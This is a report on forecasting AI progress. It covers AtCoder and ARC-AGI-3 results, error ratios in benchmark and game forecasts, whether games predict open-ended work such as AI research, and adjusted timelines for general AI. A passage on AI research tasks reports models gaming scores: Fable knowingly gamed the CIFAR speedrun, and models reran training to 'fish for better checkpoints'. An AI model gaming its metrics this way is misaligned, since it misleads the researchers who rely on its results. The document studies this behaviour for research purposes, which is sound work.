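AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, holds an annual final for some of the world's best competitive programmers. In 2025 an OpenAI model entered the heuristic final, in which contestants spend ten hours improving an approximate answer to one problem. It came second of twelve, behind Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote that humanity had won "(for now)". Heise's *AI loses in coding duel* reported that he beat the model by about 9.5%.

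In 2026 an OpenAI system took first place in the algorithm final, where the problems have exact answers. It solved all five and scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. The previous year's second place came in a final that tests different skills, so the two results don't measure a year's improvement on one task.

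No outsider seems to have published a dated forecast with a probability for either result. The closest is a remark that Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, made during the 2026 contest. He had expected the system to solve every problem, but two were harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen, and the system took more than two hours to solve them. He also said that the team couldn't have solved most of the problems six months earlier. An insider's expectation during the event is a poor test of forecasting, so it shouldn't be counted alongside Kurzweil's chess forecast.

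AtCoder is more useful as evidence of how quickly AI can move through the range of human skill. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, another programming contest, for school students, OpenAI's system rose from the 49th percentile in 2024 to the 98th in 2025. Chess programs improved far more slowly, though Olympiad contestants are already well above beginners. At that pace, a forecast that is only one year late can misjudge how a system compares with about half the contestants.

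### ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of games

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests and contests, launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. The test consists of hundreds of turn-based games handmade by human designers. Players get no instructions, rules or stated goal, so they have to experiment to work out what counts as winning. ARC Prize (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while leading AI models scored 0.26%.

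Unlike chess and MATH, ARC-AGI-3 combines games that have a clear result with a hidden set that a program can't practise millions of times in advance. A program's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public.

Less than six months after ARC-AGI-3 launched, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard setup and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came from the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. In the standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write. The adapted harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations.

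TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), it did so only with an adapted harness. The harness affected Astra's score more than how long the model reasoned. Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting with the adapted harness, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard one.

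Two Manifold markets recorded forecasts between the launch and Astra's result, and both prices date from after mid-April. One, *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, used ARC Prize's verified scores. The other, *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, was about whether a model would match the human baseline. The last column gives Brier scores. Lower is better, and a guess of 50% scores 0.25.

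| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% before July 2026 | 15% | Apparently not | 0.02 |
| 50% before 2027 | 52% | Yes, by 3 September | 0.23 |
| Human baseline in 2026, adapted setup | 16% | Yes | 0.71 |
| Human baseline in 2026, standard setup | 16% | Not by early December | 0.03 so far |

The traders' median date for a score of 50% was late December. Astra passed that score in early September, which gives an error ratio between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on when the traders set their price. Their forecast was too late, but they had given a 37% chance of this happening in the second half of 2026, so the result should not have greatly surprised them.

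The forecast about the human baseline is either very good or very bad, depending entirely on the harness. The market's wording left the choice of harness to ARC Prize, which now publishes both results. Traders in the market were already arguing about what the human baseline meant. ARC Prize first compared models with the second-best person on each level, then switched to the median person in April, which raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

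Traders also had evidence that the setup mattered. A comment on another Manifold market, about which laboratory would reach 50% first, pointed to a simple harness with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 80% on the public games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the setup also affected its own model's scores. A careful forecaster in spring 2026 would have given a separate probability for each setup.

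Some traders were wrong because they underestimated how efficiently models would play. One expected models to finish the games by the end of the year but score only 4% to 25% because they would waste so many actions. Before the launch, ARC Prize had similarly predicted that models would need far more exploration than people. But with the adapted harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

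Independent developers improved quickly too. The best agent in a summer 2025 preview contest scored 12.58%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. The winner of the 2026 contest scored 72.56%, Faisal reported. Entries had to run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open-source model on a single graphics card. It learned during play by writing confirmed rules and failed guesses into files, and never trained on the test games.

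### Forecasts of the earlier ARC tests

The two previous ARC tests used visual puzzles instead of games, and forecasters made opposite errors about them. For the original test, the four people who answered Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) gave a median forecast of July 2026. The question opened in July 2024, and a system reached 85% that December, for an error ratio of about 0.2.

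For ARC-AGI-2, the harder sequel, traders in Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* market at one point expected the winner of that year's contest to score 41.5%. The winner scored 24.03% (ARC Prize, 2025), so the error ratio was at least 1.7. The crowd on Good Judgment Open did better, giving a 54% probability to the correct range of 20% to 30%, though its final forecast may have come much closer to the deadline. A year later the winning score was 91.25%, so the Manifold forecast would have been far too low for 2026.

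### Which way the errors lean

Forecasters tend to expect benchmark progress later than it happens. Of the 11 median or average forecasts here that can be converted into error ratios, six were clearly too late, three were too early and two were about right. The median ratio is about 0.7, so progress typically took about 70% of the time forecasters expected. Forecasts in the 2019 and 2022 tournaments also tended to be too late. The tournaments are better evidence than the 11 forecasts, which include Steinhardt's famous contest and a question that only four people answered.

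The tendency to underestimate scores has become smaller since 2021, at least for forecasts a year ahead. Its size also depends on how high scores already are, because a forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low, while a model scoring 7% has room to improve by much more than forecasters expect.

Olympiad gold is the only well-documented case for competitions, and most forecasters were far too pessimistic about it. Christiano, Yudkowsky, the superforecasters and the experts all erred by predicting it too late, but their errors should be counted as one surprise because they concern the same event.

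Forecasts about games were not consistently late. Go forecasts were mostly late, chess forecasts went both ways, and the game programmers' lists for 2000 and 2010 were slightly early. But most game forecasts date from before 2016 and nearly all the benchmark forecasts from after 2019, so the difference may come from the period rather than the type of test. ARC-AGI-3 helps to separate these explanations because it is recent but consists of games. Its one datable median forecast was late, like most of the benchmark forecasts. The researchers surveyed in 2022 were also late on most milestones unrelated to benchmarks. Both results suggest that the speed of recent progress explains much of the lateness in benchmark forecasts, though neither is conclusive.

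Benchmarks are the better reference class for forecasting what language models will do next year, because the benchmark forecasts are recent and several complete lists of them exist. They are much less useful for forecasting general AI in 2050, since hardly any benchmark forecast covered more than a few years. One longer forecast already looks too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later expert panel, 23% expected AI to solve FrontierMath by 2030, according to Aigazine, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026. Games and the distant survey milestones remain the main source of forecasts made decades ahead whose target dates have passed.

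## Judging whether games tell us about open-ended work

Past cases are a valid *reference class* for a new one if the new case shares the features that drove the outcome in the old ones. Other resemblances, such as the fact that people call both chess and running a company "strategic", don't matter. Deep Blue won at chess because a computer could generate the legal moves and examine the positions that followed, and no computer can do that for a company.

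Which features matter depends on what the forecaster wants to carry over from games. The pace of progress depends mostly on features of the work, while forecasting errors depend more on what forecasters knew about current projects and whether they calculated a date or guessed. Games could therefore be a poor guide to how fast machines will improve at *open-ended work* (work with no fixed rules, no agreed score and no easy way to check every result) but still be a fair guide to how people will misjudge that pace.

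### The features behind the game results

Five features of games explain much of what machines achieved at them. The rules are fixed, everyone agrees on the score, and a perfect simulator is easy to build, because a copy of a board game inside a computer is the game itself. The fourth feature is almost unlimited practice, which the simulator makes possible, and the fifth is a clear moment of victory. AlphaZero's training relied on the first four, while the fifth matters mainly to people scoring forecasts, who need a date for when the milestone was reached.

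| Feature | Mathematics | Software engineering | AI research | Running a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes, for proofs | Partly: users change their minds | Few | Few: rivals and laws change |
| Agreed score | For proofs, but not for choosing problems | Tests, which can miss what users need | For narrow targets such as training speed | Profit, but over what period? |
| Perfect, cheap simulator | A proof checker | Usually: run the program | No: experiments are slow and costly | No |
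| Unlimited practice | Nearly, for proofs | Nearly, for small tasks | Only on small experiments | No |
| Clear moment of victory | When a proof settles a famous problem | On a well-specified task | Seldom | No |

The table's entries are judgements, and every job in it mixes checkable tasks with others. Research is harder to score reliably than it may look, whereas a chess result doesn't depend on who the arbiter is. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

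Practising the exact task matters less than it did for AlphaZero. The leading models did well on ARC-AGI-3, at least with an adapted setup, although nobody could train them on its hidden games. So AI could still progress quickly at a job that has no simulator, if skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to it. How far such skills carry over is the central question about METR's recent results, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

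### Mathematics as a middle case

Proving theorems resembles a game because a program can check formal proofs and an AI system can learn from the ones that pass, as AlphaProof did. But mathematicians also have to decide which theorems are worth proving, and no comparable program can check those decisions.

Machines have improved quickly at the checkable half. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November.

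Progress on the other half is harder to see. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds "very little evidence" that current systems can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Such evidence would also be slow to arrive. In an interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, discussed how confirming a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. A system that learns by trial and error needs feedback much sooner than that.

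The 2016 survey's milestone for research mathematics, which respondents expected in about 2060, covered both posing problems and solving them, so a single forecast could hide two very different errors. A strict scorer could still call the milestone unmet, because people posed the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis long before any machine attempted them. But if the survey had asked only about proving theorems that people had already posed, a date of 2060 would have been more than 30 years too late.

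### Patel's case for carrying the lesson over

Patel treats mathematics as a preview of AI research. His argument doesn't require games or proofs to resemble ordinary jobs:

1. AI systems are already extremely good at well-scoped mathematical problems.
2. Much of AI research consists of similar problems, because laboratories mainly care whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and care less about why.
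3. AI will therefore match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.
4. Those AI researchers will then speed up progress so much that AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030.

He also uses the second step to answer Ord. He accepts that AI progress in mathematics has favoured the parts that are easy to verify, but replies that a system solved a Millennium Prize problem anyway. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value the invention of group theory above a long list of settled conjectures. In AI research, he writes, "the priorities are exactly reversed", and trying a long list of ideas to see what helps would be enormously valuable.

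Patel's example is the transformer, a design published in 2017 that underlies today's language models. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Patel takes this as a sign that persistence and a talent for connecting ideas from neighbouring fields would uncover many more such advances. But Douglas knows which ideas turned out to matter. A system working in 2015 would have had to test many combinations that led nowhere, and each test would have used computing time.

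Patel also has evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. He reports that METR found Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks at twice the pace of a year earlier, and that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. This is the strongest of his figures, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

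His other figures are better evidence of heavy use than of results. During the summer, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

This argument doesn't require current models to be good at most jobs. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because such models lack basic abilities to learn. He expects automated AI research to remove those limits, so the argument depends heavily on whether AI research is enough like proving theorems for models to automate it.

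### The case against

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They disagree about what success at easily checked tasks shows. Most tests of whether AI can do AI research use such tasks, and they see "a growing chasm" between performance on those and on open-ended ones.

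They also argue that human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, more than progress in capabilities will. If AI finds new drugs faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. This is a good reason to expect AI's effects to arrive later than AI itself. It has little bearing on when general AI will arrive if the term means a system that *can* do all intellectual work, since such a system could exist before most employers had found a use for it. The delay matters more for forecasts of an economy in which machines do the work.

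The dispute over when general AI will arrive is mostly about the gap between verifiable tasks and open-ended work. Patel could accept that this gap exists and still be right about the date if AI research consists mostly of verifiable tasks.

### Results on AI research tasks

Some AI research is much like a game. In the CIFAR speedrun, entrants compete to train a small image-recognition program the fastest, and a run takes about two seconds. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Anthropic's Fable cut the best known time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds. Two other models, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, had failed to improve on it.

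Models did much worse when each experiment was expensive. In a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a technique for *post-training*, the later stage of training a language model. It compared their techniques with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training, and the model seems to have copied older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

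This fits poorly with Patel's second step, because the problem was well scoped and had an agreed score. The models may have had too little practice. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), which is enough for more than five million two-second runs if each run uses one GPU, but for far fewer post-training experiments. With so few attempts, a researcher needs good judgement about which ideas to try.

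Newer models fell short of the human paper's result even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the paper's method, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they add that progress has been exceptionally fast. Their test covers only one human method, so it doesn't measure how models would do on easier or more incremental ideas.

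Both tests also showed that a score can be easier to exploit in research than in chess. Fable gamed the speedrun, sometimes knowingly, and people had to regrade its work. In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A chess program can't do this because checkmate is the goal itself, while a training score is only a proxy for what researchers want.

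Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research tasks with no built-in score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas language models adopt and one about detecting when data in tables has changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and processors for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6.

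The scores were 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their hypotheses resembled the authors' first ideas, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers objected to the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

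The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them harsher. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan co-authored the study, so it isn't independent support for their view. But the automated reviewers rejected most of the drafts too, and another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

Agents that choose their own research question also have to find one that matters. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that produced five papers without human research input. AI reviewers judged these papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop, but rated their novelty and generality low. The study identifies forming questions that matter as the skill that needs the most work, much as Ord does for mathematics.

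### Pace on work that is hard to score

Evidence from METR suggests that models do better on checkable tasks than on open-ended ones. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward on verifiable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

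It is less clear whether the gap is growing. METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year ago, and rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This improvement can't be compared with a doubling of task length, because the two scales have no common unit. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam tried to quantify the gap by comparing the length of tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google with the lengths implied by benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

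A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI performance on real work improved as fast as it does on METR's benchmark tasks, doubling every 3.6 months, it would be about a year and a half behind. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal figure has grown much more slowly. If so, the delay is longer and growing. But his comparison covers only a few months, and people estimated the benchmark lengths from other scores.

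Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by Epoch AI's standards for its staff. The best models scored 65% on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, met the standard for an employee. Running a business would be harder still, because it also requires deciding which tasks are worth doing.

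AI's record in games is a reasonable guide to how fast it will progress only on the parts of a job that resemble games, and the other parts may slow down the whole job. Suppose AI makes 80% of a research project ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The project then takes 28% of the original time, making it about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time, the project would be only five times faster.

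A reliable automatic judge of open-ended work could change this, because developers could then train models on its judgments much as they trained AlphaZero on wins. Kirgis and colleagues found a hint that such a judge might be possible. The agents' reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so the rejections don't show whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones. Testing it on both kinds would do more to settle the disagreement between Patel and Kapoor's group than another AI victory at a game.

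Some forecasters already treat games and general AI as separate questions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November debate hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, by 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, expects superintelligence in 2027, which presumably could beat the games too. If both men expect AI to beat the games, its success would be almost no evidence of which of them is right about general AI.

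### Whether forecasters' errors carry over

Many causes of the errors in forecasting game milestones were unrelated to games' fixed rules or clear scores. David Levy didn't foresee who would start working on Go. Rémi Coulom gave a reporter a round number. Survey respondents changed their answers by decades when the wording changed. People can make the same mistakes when forecasting AI's progress at open-ended work, such as AI research or running a business. These errors can therefore be relevant to such forecasts even if progress in games is a poor guide to how fast AI will improve at open-ended work.

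Forecasts about open-ended work may be even worse than forecasts about games. The best chess forecasts extrapolated from years of ratings, but no comparable ratings exist for choosing research questions. Forecasters must rely on judgement, which was generally less accurate than extrapolation for both chess and Go, so they should give wide ranges.

The *direction* of the errors in game forecasts is much harder to apply to open-ended work. Kirgis and colleagues provide a rare complete list of forecasts about such work, because they surveyed twelve of their coauthors before showing them any results.

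| Question about the agents | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Would a paper earn at least a weak accept? | Median 30% | No |
| Would there be minor findings of interest? | Median 60% | Yes |
| Would they get stuck in errors they couldn't fix? | 9 of 11 expected it | No |
| Would they take shortcuts a skilled researcher wouldn't? | 10 of 12 expected it | Yes |
| Would the paper have obvious formatting faults? | 7 of 11 expected it | Yes, it was too long |
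| Could they review their own work productively? | Half expected it | No |

The coauthors' clearest mistake was to underestimate the agents' engineering, which was the easiest part of the project to check. They were about right on the parts that needed judgement. Forecasters have recently made the same kind of mistake elsewhere. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR staff member writes that, of the predictions they made on 14 January, those about software engineering felt "much too conservative" a month later.

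Six answers about two papers are thin evidence that people underestimate AI at checkable work and judge it fairly well at the rest. The researchers surveyed in 2016 also expected too much of StarCraft programs, although StarCraft has fixed rules and a clear winner. People could also start to overestimate AI. Patel says that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away, and he now expects it sooner, largely because of progress in mathematics. The change may be correct, but it would be an overcorrection if AI research turns out to be less like mathematics than he thinks. Forecasters of the MATH benchmark overcorrected slightly after a similar surprise.

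Errors in forecasts about open-ended work will also be harder to score. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol has a clear date, but scorers could already disagree about a forecast that AI would design useful evaluations by the end of 2026. One could cite METR's "borderline above the bar" rating for the newest models, and another could cite the staff who didn't find any of the designs useful.

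## A worked adjustment of a general-AI forecast

A forecast date for general AI implies a predicted wait, like the ten years Herbert Simon predicted for chess. If past waits were usually between a third and three times as long as predicted, the same range is a reasonable first guess for a new forecast. Calculating the range requires a list of error ratios (actual wait divided by predicted wait), their average and a measure of how much they vary.

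### Six forecasts about chess and Go

The waits below end with Deep Blue's win in May 1997 or AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016.

| Forecast | Predicted wait, years | Actual wait, years | Error ratio | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, chess, 1957 | 10 | 39.5 | 3.95 | 2.0 |
| Kurzweil, chess, 1990 | 8 | 7 | 0.88 | −0.2 |
| Thompson, chess, about 1980 | 31 | 17 | 0.55 | −0.9 |
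| Hut, Go, 1997 | 100 | 18.6 | 0.19 | −2.4 |
| Yamashita, Go, 2011 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.3 |
| Coulom, Go, 2014 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.18 | −2.4 |

Small differences in dating have little effect on the ratios for long waits. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* counts Simon's ten years from the 1958 printed version instead of the speech, which lowers his ratio only to 3.9. The effect is larger for Coulom, whose ratio rises from 0.18 to 0.30 if we date the Go milestone to 2017, as Grace prefers.

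Four of the six forecasts were too late, but the plain average of the six ratios is 1.17, which would suggest that forecasters were slightly too early. The average is above 1 only because of Simon's ratio. Early errors dominate a plain average because their ratios can be any number above 1, while the ratios for late errors must lie between 0 and 1.

Taking logarithms fixes this, because a wait four times as long as predicted and one a quarter as long then count as errors of equal size. In base 2, a logarithm of 1 means the wait was twice as long as predicted, and −1 means it was half as long. The logarithms average −0.6, so the typical wait was about two-thirds of the predicted one (2^−0.6 ≈ 0.66). Their standard deviation is 1.7, which corresponds to a factor of 3.3. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, about two in three waits should be between 0.2 and 2.1 times as long as predicted.

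The spread is more trustworthy than the centre. Without Simon the centre falls to 0.46, and without Hut and Coulom it rises to 1.24, so the direction of the error depends on which forecasts are chosen. Even if the six were a random sample of independent forecasts, the 95% interval for the true centre would run from 0.2 to 2.3. They are not random, because people remember them for being striking, and they are not independent, because only two events decided all six. Selection can also hide a forecaster's misses. AGIRecord's *Ray Kurzweil* notes that Kurzweil made his forecast alongside others for the 1990s that did not come true on time, such as speech recognition replacing keyboards.

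Phelps and Whitley's Usenet thread, which reported the 1989 chess poll, provides a small check because it preserves every answer given to the question in March 1993. Six people predicted when a computer would beat the world champion: 1994, 1996, 2003, 2008, 2020 and, from the chess programmer Robert Hyatt, the decade from 2010 to 2020. With Hyatt's answer set at 2015, their ratios have a centre of 0.5 and a spread of 3.6. The six forecasts varied as much as the famous ones made over half a century, even though these six people were looking at the same programs in the same week.

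(A seventh said a match would never happen, because no champion would agree to one. That is an infinite predicted wait, with a ratio of zero and no logarithm, so the calculation has to leave it out, which makes the group look less pessimistic than it was.)

Hyatt answered 2000 in the 1989 poll, a ratio of 0.7. By 1993 he had spent years on one problem, how a program can tell whether an isolated passed pawn is a strength or a weakness, and had concluded that the solution was further away than he had thought. His new answer has a ratio of about 0.2.

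### Milestones that nobody has reached

The researcher surveys listed their milestones before the outcomes were known. Asterisk's table gives the dates on which AI reached 11 of the 32 milestones from 2016. Their ratios, counted in whole years from 2016, range from 0.5 for writing simple Python programs to 1.2 for sorting long lists. The centre is 0.76 and the spread is only 1.4.

Those figures are misleading because they leave out the 21 milestones that AI had not reached when Scott Alexander scored the list in 2023. Statisticians call such cases *censored* because the wait has not ended and only its minimum length is known. A milestone that respondents expected in 2020 and that was still unmet in 2023 has a ratio of at least 7/4, or 1.75. One they expected in 2026 would count only if AI had reached it early, giving it a ratio below 1. Leaving out the unmet milestones therefore makes forecasters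 look more pessimistic than they were.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They usually solve it with the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, which also works here. It takes the ratios from smallest to largest and, at each one, calculates the share of milestones still under observation that AI reached at that ratio. A milestone AI has not yet reached stays under observation only until its minimum ratio is passed.

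| Error ratio | Milestones still under observation | Reached at this ratio | Estimated share with a higher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 | 2 | 93% |
| 0.6 | 26 | 4 | 79% |
| 1.0 | 11 | 2 | 64% |
| 1.1 | 8 | 1 | 56% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 2 | 38% |

The share falls below half at 1.2, which is the estimated median. The median for the reached milestones alone is 0.6, so including the unmet ones doubles it and reverses the apparent direction of the error. Fitting a bell curve to the logarithms, with each unmet milestone assumed to lie somewhere above its minimum, also gives a centre of about 1.2, with a spread of about 1.7.

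One weakness of this method is that it assumes long forecasts miss by the same factor as short ones. The Putnam mathematics milestone, which a model reached after 2023 with a ratio of about 0.3, suggests otherwise. Adding only that result to the table would bias it toward successes, which are more likely to make news than continued failures at tasks such as phone banking. A fair update has to check all 21 milestones again on the same day.

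Leaving out unmet milestones can badly distort the calculation, as the 2022 survey shows. The five milestones that ChatGPT reached soon after the survey have a typical ratio of 0.04. Multiplying a 25-year forecast for general AI by that ratio would put its arrival one year away. But 23 of the 29 milestones still open at the time of the survey were unmet when Alexander scored it a year later, which is too many to estimate a median.

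All forecasts of general AI are censored, because it has not arrived and we know only the minimum ratio of actual to forecast wait. Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do any work within twenty years has a ratio of at least 3.3, and this minimum rises every year. The minimum for the 45-year wait in the 2016 survey is only 0.23, which is almost no evidence yet of that forecast's accuracy.

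### Two current forecasts

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the forecast of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and models of AI progress. The group forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will "likely" arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. This milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. "Likely" implies a median no later than the end of 2027, about 14 months after publication.

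The other forecast is Ege Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation, from the November debate that Patel hosted. The wait until the middle of 2040 is 13.6 years.

The two forecasts have different targets. AI could replace every AI researcher while people still did most other jobs, so both dates could be right. In their update, Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That is the closest target in the update to Erdil's, but it leaves out manual work, which "full automation" may include.

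The adjustment multiplies each forecast wait by the centre of the record. It then divides the result by the spread to get the low end of the range, and multiplies it by the spread to get the high end. If the new forecasts resemble the old ones, each range below should contain the outcome about two times in three.

| Adjustment | AI replaces the best AI researchers | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
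| None | End of 2027 | Mid-2040 |
| Six famous forecasts: centre 0.66, spread 3.3 | August 2027 (February 2027 to spring 2029) | Late 2035 (2029 to 2056) |
| 2016 survey: centre 1.2, spread 1.7 | March 2028 (August 2027 to early 2029) | 2043 (2036 to 2054) |
| Date unchanged, spread 3.3 | March 2027 to summer 2030 | Early 2031 to 2071 |
| Date unchanged, spread 1.7 | July 2027 to autumn 2028 | Late 2034 to 2050 |

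Correcting for the errors in the famous forecasts would move both dates earlier, while correcting for those in the survey would move both later. Too little evidence supports either shift, so the defensible adjustments are those in the last two rows, which keep the date and widen the range.

Which spread to use depends mostly on the length of the wait. The famous forecasts were for waits of four to 100 years, so the factor of 3.3 is a fair match for Erdil's forecast. Lifland and colleagues' forecast, at 14 months, is closer to the one-year benchmark forecasts for 2025, which had ratios from 0.6 to 1.8 and varied about as much as the survey milestones. But a company's willingness to do without its human researchers has no agreed score, unlike a benchmark, which is a reason to consider the wider spread. Using it leaves roughly a one-in-five chance that the automated researcher arrives after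 2029.

### The AI Futures Project's own record

A forecaster's own past errors are usually a better guide than Simon's. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the measurable predictions in their group's best-known scenario and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. These paces give error ratios of about 1.5 and 1.3. Applying these ratios to the new forecast would move its date from the end of 2027 to between May and August 2028.

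Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in a later note to *AI 2027* that 2027 was their single most likely year for general AI and that their medians were somewhat later, so scoring the scenario isn't quite the same as scoring their forecasts. An error ratio should use the median, because a forecaster's median should be too early as often as too late. When there is a long tail of late possibilities, the most likely year comes before the median, so a scenario built around that year should usually turn out too early.

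Lifland and colleagues' newest evidence also points the other way. They estimate that AI now makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the scenario. They derived this estimate from METR's assessment of Anthropic, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

The group's dates have moved both ways within a year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he gave even odds of an automated researcher before 2029, and by November he thought one slightly more likely than not by the end of 2027. Measured from August, the November revision shortened the expected wait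 by a factor of at least 1.7 in under three months, as large as the whole spread in the survey record.

Forecasters should respond to evidence, but such movement is hard to reconcile with a narrow range. The group's separate methods don't support a narrow range either, since their median dates for the automated researcher run from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from keeping only the runs of the group's model that match the estimated speed-up, and the latest comes from extending researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them.

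### Counting the same uncertainty twice

A forecast stated as a probability distribution already has a range, so widening it by the historical spread may count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose Erdil's distribution around 2040 already had a spread of 3.3. Treating the record of past errors as a second, independent source of error would raise the spread to 5.3 and move the late end of his range from 2071 to about 2099. Nothing about chess or Go could justify those extra 28 years, because a good distribution should already account for how far past forecasts missed.

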